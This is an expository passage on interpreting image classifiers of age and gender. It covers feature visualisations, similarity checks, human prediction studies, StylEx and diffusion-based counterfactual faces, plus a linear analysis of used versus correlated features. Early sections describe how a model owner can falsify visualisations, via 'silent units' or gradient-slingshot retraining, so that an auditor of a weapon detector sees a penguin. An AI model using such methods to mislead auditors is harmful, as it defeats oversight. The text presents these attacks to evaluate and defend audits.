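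A second method exploits the unusually high activations that optimised inputs produce, and needs no detector. In ResNet-50, the researchers added to each unit in one layer an extra filter whose output stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value they had recorded for photographs. Photographs never reach that threshold, so these "silent units" have no effect on them. Optimisation pushes the activation past the threshold, and the extra filter then dominates the resulting image. The optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

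It is also possible to falsify the pictures without adding any parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain an existing network so that the optimisation slides towards a picture of their choice. They assume that the attacker knows what kind of noise the optimisation starts from. In the region between this starting noise and the target picture $q_t$, they train the unit's activation to approximate

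$$C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q_t - q\rVert^2,$$

which is a smooth hill with the target at its summit. Here $q$ is the current picture and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. A second term in the training error penalises changes in the network's activations for real photographs.

In ResNet-50, this manipulation gave the "wolf spider" output a picture with the eyes and spotted fur of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Larger networks were easier to manipulate. The researchers also staged an audit of a weapon detector trained on deliberately false labels to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, the optimised image for the network's "assault rifle" direction showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the fault. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98% of other weapons.

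As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the real photographs that activate the unit most. After the manipulation, the hundred highest-scoring photographs for the rifle direction were mostly the same as before, and none showed a penguin. However, *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can also manipulate which photographs score highest. Checking both the optimised image and the top photographs makes deception harder but does not rule it out.

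These attacks matter directly to a regulator who receives a trait model from a company with something to hide. Most researchers who interpret a face classifier trained it themselves or got it from someone with no reason to deceive them. For them, the fooling circuit shows only that step 2 can fail completely while accuracy hardly changes, so good accuracy is no evidence that an optimised image describes how the model treats real photographs.

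### The similarity check on an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary Inception-V1 processes photographs and optimised images, to test whether the premise also fails in a network that nobody has tampered with. They reasoned that an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat.

They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each class output. For a pair of images, they ranked all the activations in a layer from weakest to strongest and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Let $S_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $S_{\text{opt}}$ the average between a class's optimised images and its photographs. They rescaled the result as

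$$r = \frac{S_{\text{opt}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

An optimised cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as another photographed cat does if $r = 1$, and no more than a photographed pizza does if $r = 0$.

$r$ was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. This rise is partly expected, because the program was increasing the activation of a unit in the final layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

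Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and edges and still show a cat. But the low values continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. The network seems to classify the optimised image as a cat without relying much on the units it normally uses to do so.

A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might fail this check, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of new pictures of ImageNet classes and one of classes not in ImageNet. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although optimised images may be far stranger than the photographs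 in either collection.

The evidence is narrower than the paper's conclusion that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The check covered one network, one method of making the images, ten classes and only the output units. An image can also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass and whose optimised image realistically shows cows on grass. The image would pass, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Similarly, a lifelike picture of a man with stubble and short hair could pass even if the classifier responds only to the hair.

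On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also ask people who propose new methods to run the similarity check.

The check would need some adapting for a model of a human trait. An age model has no classes, so a researcher would have to compare photographs with similar predicted ages. For a gender classifier trained on portraits, every photograph shows a face, so $S_{\text{same}}$ and $S_{\text{diff}}$ might be almost equal in many layers. The formula would then divide by a number close to zero.

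### Methods that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran a version of the check on its own images and reported a much better result. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and looks for the image that maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the new image close to the original as the network represents it, which is a different requirement from keeping the pixels close. The resulting images activated the network much as photographs of the target class did. On average they were even more similar to those photographs than the photographs were to one another. When the researchers removed the penalty, the images drifted back towards ordinary feature visualisations.

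This is good evidence that optimised images can take a natural route through the network, though part of the success is expected because the penalty directly pushes activations towards those of a real photograph. An image that takes a natural route can still be misinterpreted. The researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise its score for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. The iguana acquired features of a school bus, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the original. To prevent this mistake, they added a heatmap that hides the changes wherever the original photograph did not contribute to the score.

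If optimising a portrait towards "male" adds stubble to a smooth chin, the stubble may indicate what would raise the model's "male" score, but it does not explain the original portrait's score.

Görgün and colleagues match the activations of real photographs instead of using maximisation. They record the distribution of activations in each channel at several layers for 50 photographs of a class, then adjust a noise image until its activations match. This discourages repetition, because a dog with six heads would produce too many strong activations in the channels for dogs' heads. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the intended class. CLIP, which was not used to make them, identified 67% correctly, compared with 69% of real photographs and 7% of images made with a version of Olah and colleagues' method. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the images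 were also closer to the right class than descriptions of images made with older methods.

Such images would probably do well in the similarity check, since the method makes them match photographs in the same activations that the check compares. But an image that copies the statistics of lawn-mower photographs will include grass whether or not grass raises the score, so it loses the main advantage of optimising from noise. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for units inside the network, and weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. When they applied the same weighting to the output for a type of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They considered the resulting picture more faithful to what the network uses, though it was harder for people to recognise.

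### Whether people can predict a unit from its picture

An optimised image that activates a unit in an unnatural way could still be useful if it helps people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units inside Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant looked at nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These reference images were either optimised or real photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. One came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

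The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing gives 50%. They also answered more confidently and almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% and 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people, and units the researchers had picked for their clear images were not significantly easier than random ones.

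The optimised images therefore carried information about how the units respond to photographs. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that people's interpretations are right but allows them to be right for many units. Geirhos and colleagues add that a reader cannot know in advance which units those are.

Asking participants to make predictions about photographs is the right way to test step 3, which is a claim about photographs, even though it may favour photographs in the comparison. A better objection is that participants could choose correctly without knowing what caused the activation. If a unit responds to lawn mowers, for example, a participant could get the right answer by matching grass with grass.

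Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task to meet that objection. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square of uniform colour. They placed the square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If optimised images isolate what causes a unit to activate, people who have seen them should be better at this than people who have seen only photographs.

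The study recruited 323 people online and showed each of them one kind of reference image or none. People who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred were right 66% to 67% of the time. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

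The results do not support the claim that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do. The claim may still hold for some units, because performance varied a great deal among them. Covering a feature with a square of fixed size is also a crude way to remove it, since a square placed over a dog's eyes might also cover half its head.

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared people's performance across a range of models and found no trend towards newer ones being easier to interpret. Larger models, larger training sets, different architectures and different training methods did not make individual units any easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues found a weak relationship between interpretability and the shape of the function. Among 84 units, people did better on those whose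 gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimisation. The correlation was 0.36, and it disappeared when the researchers measured how straight the whole route was.

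## Realistic faces made by searching inside an image generator

Much of the trouble with optimised images comes from letting the program change every pixel independently. Searching through a generator, as Nguyen and colleagues did, removes most of that freedom. A generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and one trained on photographs of faces turns almost any typical list into a plausible face. The possible lists form its latent space, which a program can search for faces that score high or low on a trait. The results look like photographs of people, and a viewer can usually describe what changed.

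### Changing the list instead of the pixels

Let $G(z)$ be the face that the generator draws from the list $z$, and let $z_0$ be the list for a starting face. The program looks for

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[f(G(z)) - \lambda\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2\bigr].$$

The term $f(G(z))$ is the trait score of the generated face. The penalty grows with the distance from the starting list, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the result close to the starting face. The list is much shorter than the picture. The StylEx system described below turns lists of 512 numbers into pictures of 196,608 pixel values, so its search cannot produce most of the grain those values could form.

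Close to $z_0$ the score changes roughly in a straight line, with one slope for each number in the list. If $g$ is the list of slopes, the best point is

$$z^{*} = z_0 + \frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

Each number therefore changes in proportion to its slope. Suppose one number adds stubble and has a slope of 3, while another shortens the hair and has a slope of 1. The new face will have more stubble and shorter hair, and the stubble number will have moved three times as far as the hair number.

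Many face generators come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random lists of numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. This training normally doesn't use trait scores.

To start from a real photograph, the program needs a list of numbers that makes the generator reproduce it. Another network, the encoder, estimates this list, but the reconstruction only approximates the original face. If the reconstruction lacks an earring that affected the score, the search will explain the score of a face without the earring. Researchers should therefore compare the scores of the photograph and its reconstruction before they alter the face.

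Diffusion models are the other common kind of generator. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, summarise how they work. Training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise increases, and a network learns to reverse the process. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time gives a new picture. To edit a photograph, a program can add only some noise, which hides fine detail but leaves the general structure, and then steer the removal of the noise with the gradient of the trait score.

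### Prototypes, morphs and counterfactual images

A prototype is the highest-scoring face anywhere in the latent space. The program searches for it from many starting points, without keeping the result close to any starting face. It still has to limit the list, because generators produce poor images from lists unlike those used in training. Geirhos and colleagues' objection to maxima also applies to prototypes, however realistic they are. For example, the two invented gender classifiers in the previous section have the same prototype, a face with full stubble and no make-up, although one relies mostly on stubble and the other mostly on make-up.

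A morph is a realistic image moved through latent space from a particular face to raise or lower its score. Since the program can score every picture along the way, a morph shows how the score changes between the extremes. It may still fail to separate the two classifiers. Suppose that a step in latent space adds stubble and removes make-up at the same rate, so that after a fraction $s$ of the path $u = s$ and $v = 1-s$. Then

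$$f_A = 0.9s + 0.1s = s, \qquad f_B = 0.1s + 0.9s = s,$$

and both classifiers give identical scores at every step. This tendency of one step to change several visible features is called entanglement.

A counterfactual image shows how little a face must change before the model gives a different answer. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the features that produces a chosen prediction. For a gender classifier, this is usually a change just large enough to switch the predicted gender. An age model has no such boundary, so the researcher must choose a target age. Ha and Bender chose 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old.

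The smallest change depends on how distance is measured. In the earlier example, the slopes were 3 for stubble and 1 for hair length. To raise the score by 10, the smallest change under ordinary straight-line distance moves the stubble number by 3 and the hair number by 1. If distance is instead the sum of the separate changes, the smallest change moves stubble by 3.33 and leaves hair alone. The model is the same in both cases and responds to hair length, so a feature that stays unchanged in a counterfactual image is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

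### Moving every relevant feature together

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, looked for a single direction that would raise a score from any starting point. They studied how memorable a picture is, using a GAN that draws everyday objects and animals and an existing network that predicts memorability. Their method moves a list $z$ to $z + \alpha\theta$. Training chooses the direction $\theta$ to minimise the average of

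$$\bigl[f(G(z+\alpha\theta)) - (f(G(z)) + \alpha)\bigr]^2$$

over 400,000 random lists, so that a step of size $\alpha$ changes the score by about $\alpha$.

As $\alpha$ rose, the main object became larger, rounder and more central, and the picture became brighter and less cluttered. Measurements confirmed most of these impressions. The researchers asked online workers to watch a stream of generated pictures and press a key when one repeated. The odds that people recognised a repeat roughly doubled from the lowest $\alpha$ to the highest. Other workers found the altered pictures no easier to tell from photographs, so people are unlikely to have remembered them better simply because they looked fake.

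This is a strong test of the combined changes, but it does not separate their effects. Object size and brightness were each related to memory, but they rose together along the same path. The test also depends on researchers being able to measure the trait by showing generated pictures to people. They can do this for memorability and could do it for rated trustworthiness, but not for chronological age, because a generated face has no true age.

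A follow-up, *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022), found several directions for each property, which is more informative than finding one, although each direction can still mix features. In its comparison, predicted memorability rose by 0.90 per unit of $\alpha$, against 0.52 for GANalyze. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets a stricter standard for counterfactual images. Ideally, each image should change a single concept, and a set of them should together reveal all the relevant features.

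### StylEx and the search for separate attributes

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) came closest to that standard for face classifiers. Its system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts its list into a larger set of settings called style coordinates. These control successive stages of the drawing, and earlier research had found that changing one coordinate often changes just one visible feature.

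An ordinary generator might leave out a small detail that matters to the classifier, so Lang and colleagues trained theirs with the classifier's output. For each photograph $x$, an encoder produces a code $E(x)$. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's answer $C(x)$ and draws a reconstruction $x'$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

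The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual contest with a discriminator, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard regulariser for StyleGAN2. $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the reconstruction is from the photograph in its pixels, in a network's measure of visual similarity and in its code. The classifier loss is

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\bigr] = \sum_k C_k(x')\log\frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)},$$

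where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the classifier gives the photograph and the reconstruction the same probabilities. If a reconstruction lost the grey hair that had made a face count as old, this term would rise.

However, the preserved detail need not be visible, because a faint pattern that reproduces the right probability would reduce the classifier loss just as well as grey hair.

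A procedure called AttFind then searches the style coordinates. To find what makes faces look older to the classifier, it works as follows:

1. It collects faces that the classifier labels "young".
2. It moves one coordinate up or down in each face, redraws the face and records the change in the logit for "old". It does this for every coordinate in both directions.
3. It averages the changes over the faces and discards any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
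4. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. It removes the faces that this change affected strongly, then repeats the search on the rest until no faces remain or it has found enough attributes.

Because of step 5, an attribute's place in the results depends on which attributes were chosen before it. If stubble and a moustache both raise the "male" score of the same faces, choosing stubble first removes those faces, and the moustache may never be chosen. AttFind can also rank attributes for a single face, or add them one after another until the predicted class changes.

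Wevolver's article *Interactive StylEx system aims to unveil how a classifier operates* lists stubble, a moustache, lipstick and eyebrow thickness among the attributes StylEx found for perceived gender. The top four for perceived age were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair.

Lang and colleagues took 1,000 random images for each classifier and measured how often changing up to ten attributes switched the classifier's answer. They compared AttFind with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which selects the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels. They also ran AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

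| Coordinates chosen by | Generator | Perceived gender | Perceived age | Wild cat species | Sick leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | Standard | 14.3% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| AttFind | Standard | 82.7% | 93.0% | 18.9% | 58.2% |
| AttFind | Trained with classifier | 83.2% | 93.9% | 66.7% | 91.2% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement came from AttFind. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point, though it made a large difference for wild cats and leaves. The face results are therefore unlikely to depend mainly on hidden patterns learned through the classifier loss.

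The gap between the first two rows shows why it matters to change a feature and measure the response. Wu and colleagues' method finds coordinates that are associated with a label, whereas AttFind tests whether changing a coordinate changes the classifier's score. A coordinate can differ between young and old faces but have little effect on the score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, which was not designed to explain classifiers.

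Invisible noise can also switch a classifier's answer, so a high flip rate alone would prove little. Lang and colleagues therefore tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two further animations showed the same one. They were right 96% of the time for the gender attributes and 98.3% for the age attributes, where guessing would give 50%. With Wu and colleagues' coordinates, the figures were 78.3% and 85%. Another group described each change in a few words, and everyone used the word "glasses" for one of the age coordinates.

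These answers show that a coordinate produces a consistent change that people can name, but not that the named change affected the score. If a coordinate adds glasses and also darkens the skin around the eyes, viewers will probably say "glasses", while the classifier may respond to either change. StylEx therefore gives better evidence than an ordinary morph that a model responds to a feature, but a coordinate may still combine several features. Lang and colleagues also stress that their altered images show changes in the classifier's output, which need not match any change in the true label.

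### Two attempts to reproduce StylEx

Two groups published replications in May 2022, both titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) used the only trained model that Lang and colleagues had released, which was for perceived age. They rebuilt its networks in different software, copied over the weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. The same four attributes ranked highest.

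They also repeated the recognition study with 30 people, who were right 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age. The age study reused the original animations, so it tests whether new viewers agree, not whether a newly built system would find the same attributes. When another 30 people described the changes, about 90% used the same word for the eyebrow, glasses and moustache coordinates. Only 37% used the most common word for changes to the skin ("bright"), and 30% for a change around the mouth ("tooth"). The low agreement about skin affects one of the most important findings, that skin pigmentation was the top age attribute.

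Van de Geijn and colleagues could not reproduce the results for the other classifiers or test whether training with the classifier helps, because Lang and colleagues could not release their training code and the original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors. The replicators instead trained a small version on handwritten eights and nines. Training was unstable, and in the successful run they illustrate, the classifier labelled every image "eight", so it gave the generator no useful information. They also pointed out that the face collection used for StylEx has no official age or gender labels. It is therefore unclear where the labels used to train these classifiers came from.

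Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) rewrote the training procedure and trained their own models on three collections of smaller images. In a study with 54 people, the attributes were distinct and somewhat recognisable, and changing them could switch the classifiers' answers. They caution that the low resolution and poorer quality of their images prevent a direct comparison with the original numbers.

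Van der Vleuten and colleagues also found that image quality fell as they changed more attributes. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's activations for generated and real pictures and is lower when the two sets are more alike. This complicates the main results, which allow up to ten changes per image. The faces that need the most changes are likely to be the least realistic, so their flips are the weakest evidence about how the classifier treats photographs.

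Together, the replications support AttFind well on the released age model, along with the claim that people can recognise many of the attributes it finds. They do not confirm the original flip rates with independently trained models of the same size.

### Counterfactual faces from diffusion models

Most recent methods use diffusion models or close relatives, and image quality has improved greatly. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven versions of counterfactual methods on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. For changing whether a classifier detects a smile, the FID was 107 for a 2021 method, 18.1 for an early diffusion method and 2.18 for CLEAR. CLEAR switched the classifier's answer for 99.6% of faces on this task and for 100% when the classifier judged age.

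CLEAR uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction to move at each moment to turn noise into a realistic picture. CLEAR mixes the photograph's code with noise, then moves back towards a clean image in 20 steps. At each step, it also computes the direction that would change the classifier's prediction. When the two directions conflict, CLEAR weakens the part of the classifier's direction that opposes the network's.

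Another version, which added the classifier's direction in full, switched 99.7% of the smile decisions, almost the same as before. But it made more unwanted changes, altering an average of 2.16 labelled attributes, such as hair colour or glasses, compared with 1.30 for CLEAR. When flip rates are this close to 100%, they no longer separate focused explanations from those that change much more of the face.

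CLEAR changes only the pixels that a heatmap marks most strongly, the top 5% for smiles or 12% for age, plus a small margin. It copies everything else from the original photograph. The background therefore stays the same whatever the classifier uses, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether the heatmap selected the right region. This is a particular concern for age, which affects almost the whole face. If the classifier also responds to the neck but the heatmap selects only the eyes and mouth, CLEAR will produce a convincing older face with an unchanged neck.

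Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the field has focused too narrowly on picture quality and small changes, and that methods should also aim for fidelity to the model, understandability and sufficiency. The face benchmarks give some reason to agree. Zeng and colleagues' face tests cover only smiles and age, and a method can score very well on them without anyone checking its explanation in a separate experiment.

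Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, name each change before making it. Their method, DiffEx, uses a model that handles both pictures and text to list attributes, from broad ones such as "beard" to particular styles of beard. A diffusion model edits each attribute into sample photographs, and DiffEx ranks the attributes by the classifier's average score on the edited photographs. It then tries combinations of the highest-ranked ones. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect on a perceived-age classifier's score, but changing both made a face score as much younger. AttFind could miss such a pair because it ranks single coordinates.

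StylEx and DiffEx list different features for age. StylEx's list includes skin pigmentation and hair colour, while DiffEx's top ten includes make-up, teeth, lip volume and types of beard. The researchers present DiffEx's longer list as an advantage, but the two methods explained different classifiers, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers. DiffEx's edits to faces can also make unrelated changes. Fifty people rated how well the edits avoided this, and the average was 3.2 out of 5.

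### What the generator leaves out

A search in latent space cannot find a feature that the generator cannot draw. Lang and colleagues had this problem with retinal photographs. Their generator, when trained without the classifier, drew only healthy eyes, and changing its latent coordinates never flipped the classifier's decision. That failure was easy to notice, but a partial gap could be missed. A search using a face generator that draws hair and beards well but omits small scars could still flip 90% of decisions, and the results would not show whether the classifier also responds to scars. A high flip rate shows that the features found can change many decisions, but other features may still be missing.

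Methods that describe features in words can also miss features that are not on their list of descriptions. Kazimi and colleagues accept this limit for DiffEx. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) searched the latent space of a GAN and used 40 existing labels to summarise the changes in the generated faces. Moving a face towards "male" removed make-up, lipstick and wavy hair. The labels did not cover hair length, so the summary could not include a change in it even if the pictures showed one.

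Face generators also add features, because they reproduce combinations that are common in photographs. A realistic older face may therefore include features that the model being studied doesn't use but that often appear with the ones it does, as the next section explains.

### Realistic pictures that exploit a weakness

A counterfactual image must change the model's output and stay close to the original. As *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* points out, an adversarial example does both without showing any meaningful feature. Using a generator makes adversarial changes less likely but does not prevent them. For example, a morph could visibly widen the jaw a little, while a faint texture on the cheeks accounts for most of the change in score.

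Diffusion models are vulnerable to this as well. *Back to the Feature* (2025) reports that guidance from ordinary classifiers often produces noisy, meaningless changes. One remedy adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, and follows the first classifier's gradient only so far as it roughly agrees with the second's. The pictures improve, but they then depend on both classifiers, and a reader cannot tell which one caused a change such as added stubble. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second classifier by removing parts of the gradient and restricting changes to a region chosen by a heatmap, but this again leaves it uncertain whether the heatmap chose the right region.

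In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods built on outside generators neglect the classifier's own feature space. Their method moves the classifier's internal activations across the boundary between two answers, then turns the new activations into a picture with a learned mapping. This ties the search more closely to the classifier, but the picture still depends on the mapping, which may render some internal changes badly or not at all.

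Another way to detect adversarial changes is to show the finished picture to a second model. Ha and Bender did this for an age-prediction model, using a separately trained network of the same design. They compared two ways of making faces look older or younger. The first changed pixels and used a diffusion model to filter out noise, which mostly altered skin texture and wrinkles. The second changed the latent code of a diffusion model, which altered the shape of the face and often added glasses or earrings. On a scale where the full age range is 1, the two networks' predictions differed by an average of 0.26 for the first method and 0.18 for the second, so more of the latent method's changes carried over to the second network.

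If the age model has learned an odd rule that the second model lacks, this test will make a counterfactual image that correctly reveals the rule look like an adversarial trick. Disagreement between the models therefore does not prove that a change is visually meaningless, although agreement makes it more likely that the change is meaningful.

Ha and Bender also tested the effect of glasses directly, using a separate image editor to mask the area around the eyes in CelebA-HQ photographs and paint in glasses. The age model's prediction rose by about seven years on average, by at least about five and in one case by eleven. The editor did not use the age model's gradient, so it could not have searched for a hidden pattern that affects the model. Repainting the area around the eyes can change more than the glasses, and the test used only a small set of photographs, in which the effect seemed stronger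 for men. The optimised faces first suggested that the model responds to glasses, but even with these limitations, this experiment is much better evidence for it.

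## The features a model uses and the features that accompany them

Ha and Bender's experiment with painted-on glasses does not explain why earrings also appeared on many of their altered faces. Earrings may themselves raise the predicted age, or the generator may have learned that they accompany something else that does, and added them to keep the picture natural. The finished face looks the same either way. A short calculation with a very simple model shows how this ambiguity arises and why it gets worse as the picture becomes more realistic.

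### Used features, correlates and causes

A visible feature $a$ is a used feature if the trait score $s(x)$ of a photograph $x$ differs from $s(x_a)$, where $x_a$ is the same photograph with only $a$ altered. One clean edit can therefore show that a model uses a feature on a particular face. A general claim has to specify the photographs and the size of the edit, because the effect may depend on the rest of the face. Kazimi and colleagues' age classifier, for example, hardly responded when lip colour or eye make-up changed alone, but responded strongly when both changed. An average can also hide an effect. If glasses added five years to the predicted age of every man and subtracted five from that of every woman, the average effect over equal numbers of men and women would be zero, although the model would use glasses on every face.

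A correlate is a feature that tends to occur together with a used feature or with the trait. Researchers can find correlates by counting how often they occur together in a collection of images, without editing any of the images. The model may or may not respond to a correlate, so a feature can be both a correlate and a used feature. The counts depend on the collection. For example, earrings and glasses might occur together in celebrity portraits but not in mug shots.

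A feature that a model uses, or that accompanies a trait, does not necessarily cause the trait. If it did, changing the feature in the real world would change the trait. An age model may well use grey hair, which goes with age, but dyeing the hair does not make a person younger. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medicine in *Explainable AI needs formalization*: treating a symptom can change a model's diagnosis without changing the disease.

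Visible features can cause some kinds of label that a model predicts, but not others. No feature of a face can cause a date of birth, but stubble can cause an annotator to write "male", because the annotator looked at the picture, and a defendant's appearance could in principle influence a judge's decision.

### The best face under two penalties

Suppose that a model receives only two numbers about a face, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each measured as a deviation from the average face. Its score is

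$$f(x) = w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 .$$

The weights $w$ say everything about what this model uses. Raising $x_1$ by 1 and leaving $x_2$ alone changes the score by $w_1$.

A program that looks for the highest score needs a penalty, or it will raise the numbers forever. With a plain penalty on size, it maximises $w\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$. At the best point the slopes are zero, so $w - x = 0$ and

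$$x^{*} = w .$$

A penalty on unrealistic faces needs some information about real ones. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ supplies it. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how the features vary together. The program now maximises

$$w\cdot x - \tfrac12\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x .$$

The new penalty is small for common combinations of features and large for rare ones. If the features follow a joint bell curve, it equals $-\log p(x)$ apart from a constant, which is the ideal penalty in Zhou and colleagues' account. Setting the slopes to zero gives $w - \Sigma^{-1}x = 0$, so

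$$x^{*} = \Sigma w .$$

A heavier or lighter penalty changes the length of either answer but not its direction.

Each entry of $w$ is the effect of a feature on the score, and the corresponding entry of $\Sigma w$ is that feature's covariance with the score across the collection. The realistic optimum therefore shows what high-scoring faces tend to look like.

### A feature the model ignores

Let $x_1$ be stubble and $x_2$ eyebrow thickness, each with variance 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.8. The model uses stubble only:

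$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The plain optimum has stubble and average eyebrows. The realistic optimum has stubble and much thicker eyebrows, although changing the eyebrows cannot affect this model's score.

The eyebrows thicken because of the penalty. A face with a stubble value of 1 scores 1 regardless of its eyebrows. Its penalty is about 1.39 with average eyebrows but 0.5 with eyebrows at 0.8, because that is the average eyebrow value for people with that much stubble. Anyone looking at the resulting image will see both changes but can't tell from it that the eyebrows don't affect the score.

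Weakening the realism penalties reduces this error but does not remove it. If the program halves each penalty, the eyebrows still change 0.59 times as much as the stubble. *Feature Visualization* warns that strong constraints on an image risk producing such misleading correlations.

The same article gives separating causes from correlates as the main reason to optimise an image instead of searching a collection for high-scoring photographs. The formula $x^{*}=w$ supports that argument, but $x^{*}=\Sigma w$ does not. If the features follow a bell curve, the average of all photographs with a given score also points in the direction $\Sigma w$. For a linear model, optimising with a perfect penalty on unrealistic faces would therefore produce the same mixture of features as averaging high-scoring photographs, but with much more computation.

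### A feature the model uses but the picture hides

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that $x_1$ is the darkness of the chin in a photograph and $x_2$ the darkness of the forehead. The chin is dark partly because of a signal $s$ that goes with the trait, such as stubble, and partly because of dim lighting $n$. The forehead is dark only because of the lighting:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n .$$

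If $s$ and $n$ are independent and each has variance 1, the best model subtracts the forehead from the chin and recovers $s$ exactly. Then

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The realistic optimum has a dark chin and an ordinary forehead. Darkening the forehead by 1 in an image editor lowers the score by 1, as much as lightening the chin by 1 would, but a viewer would conclude from the realistic optimum that the forehead is irrelevant. The plain optimum makes the forehead unnaturally bright, which shows that it affects the score.

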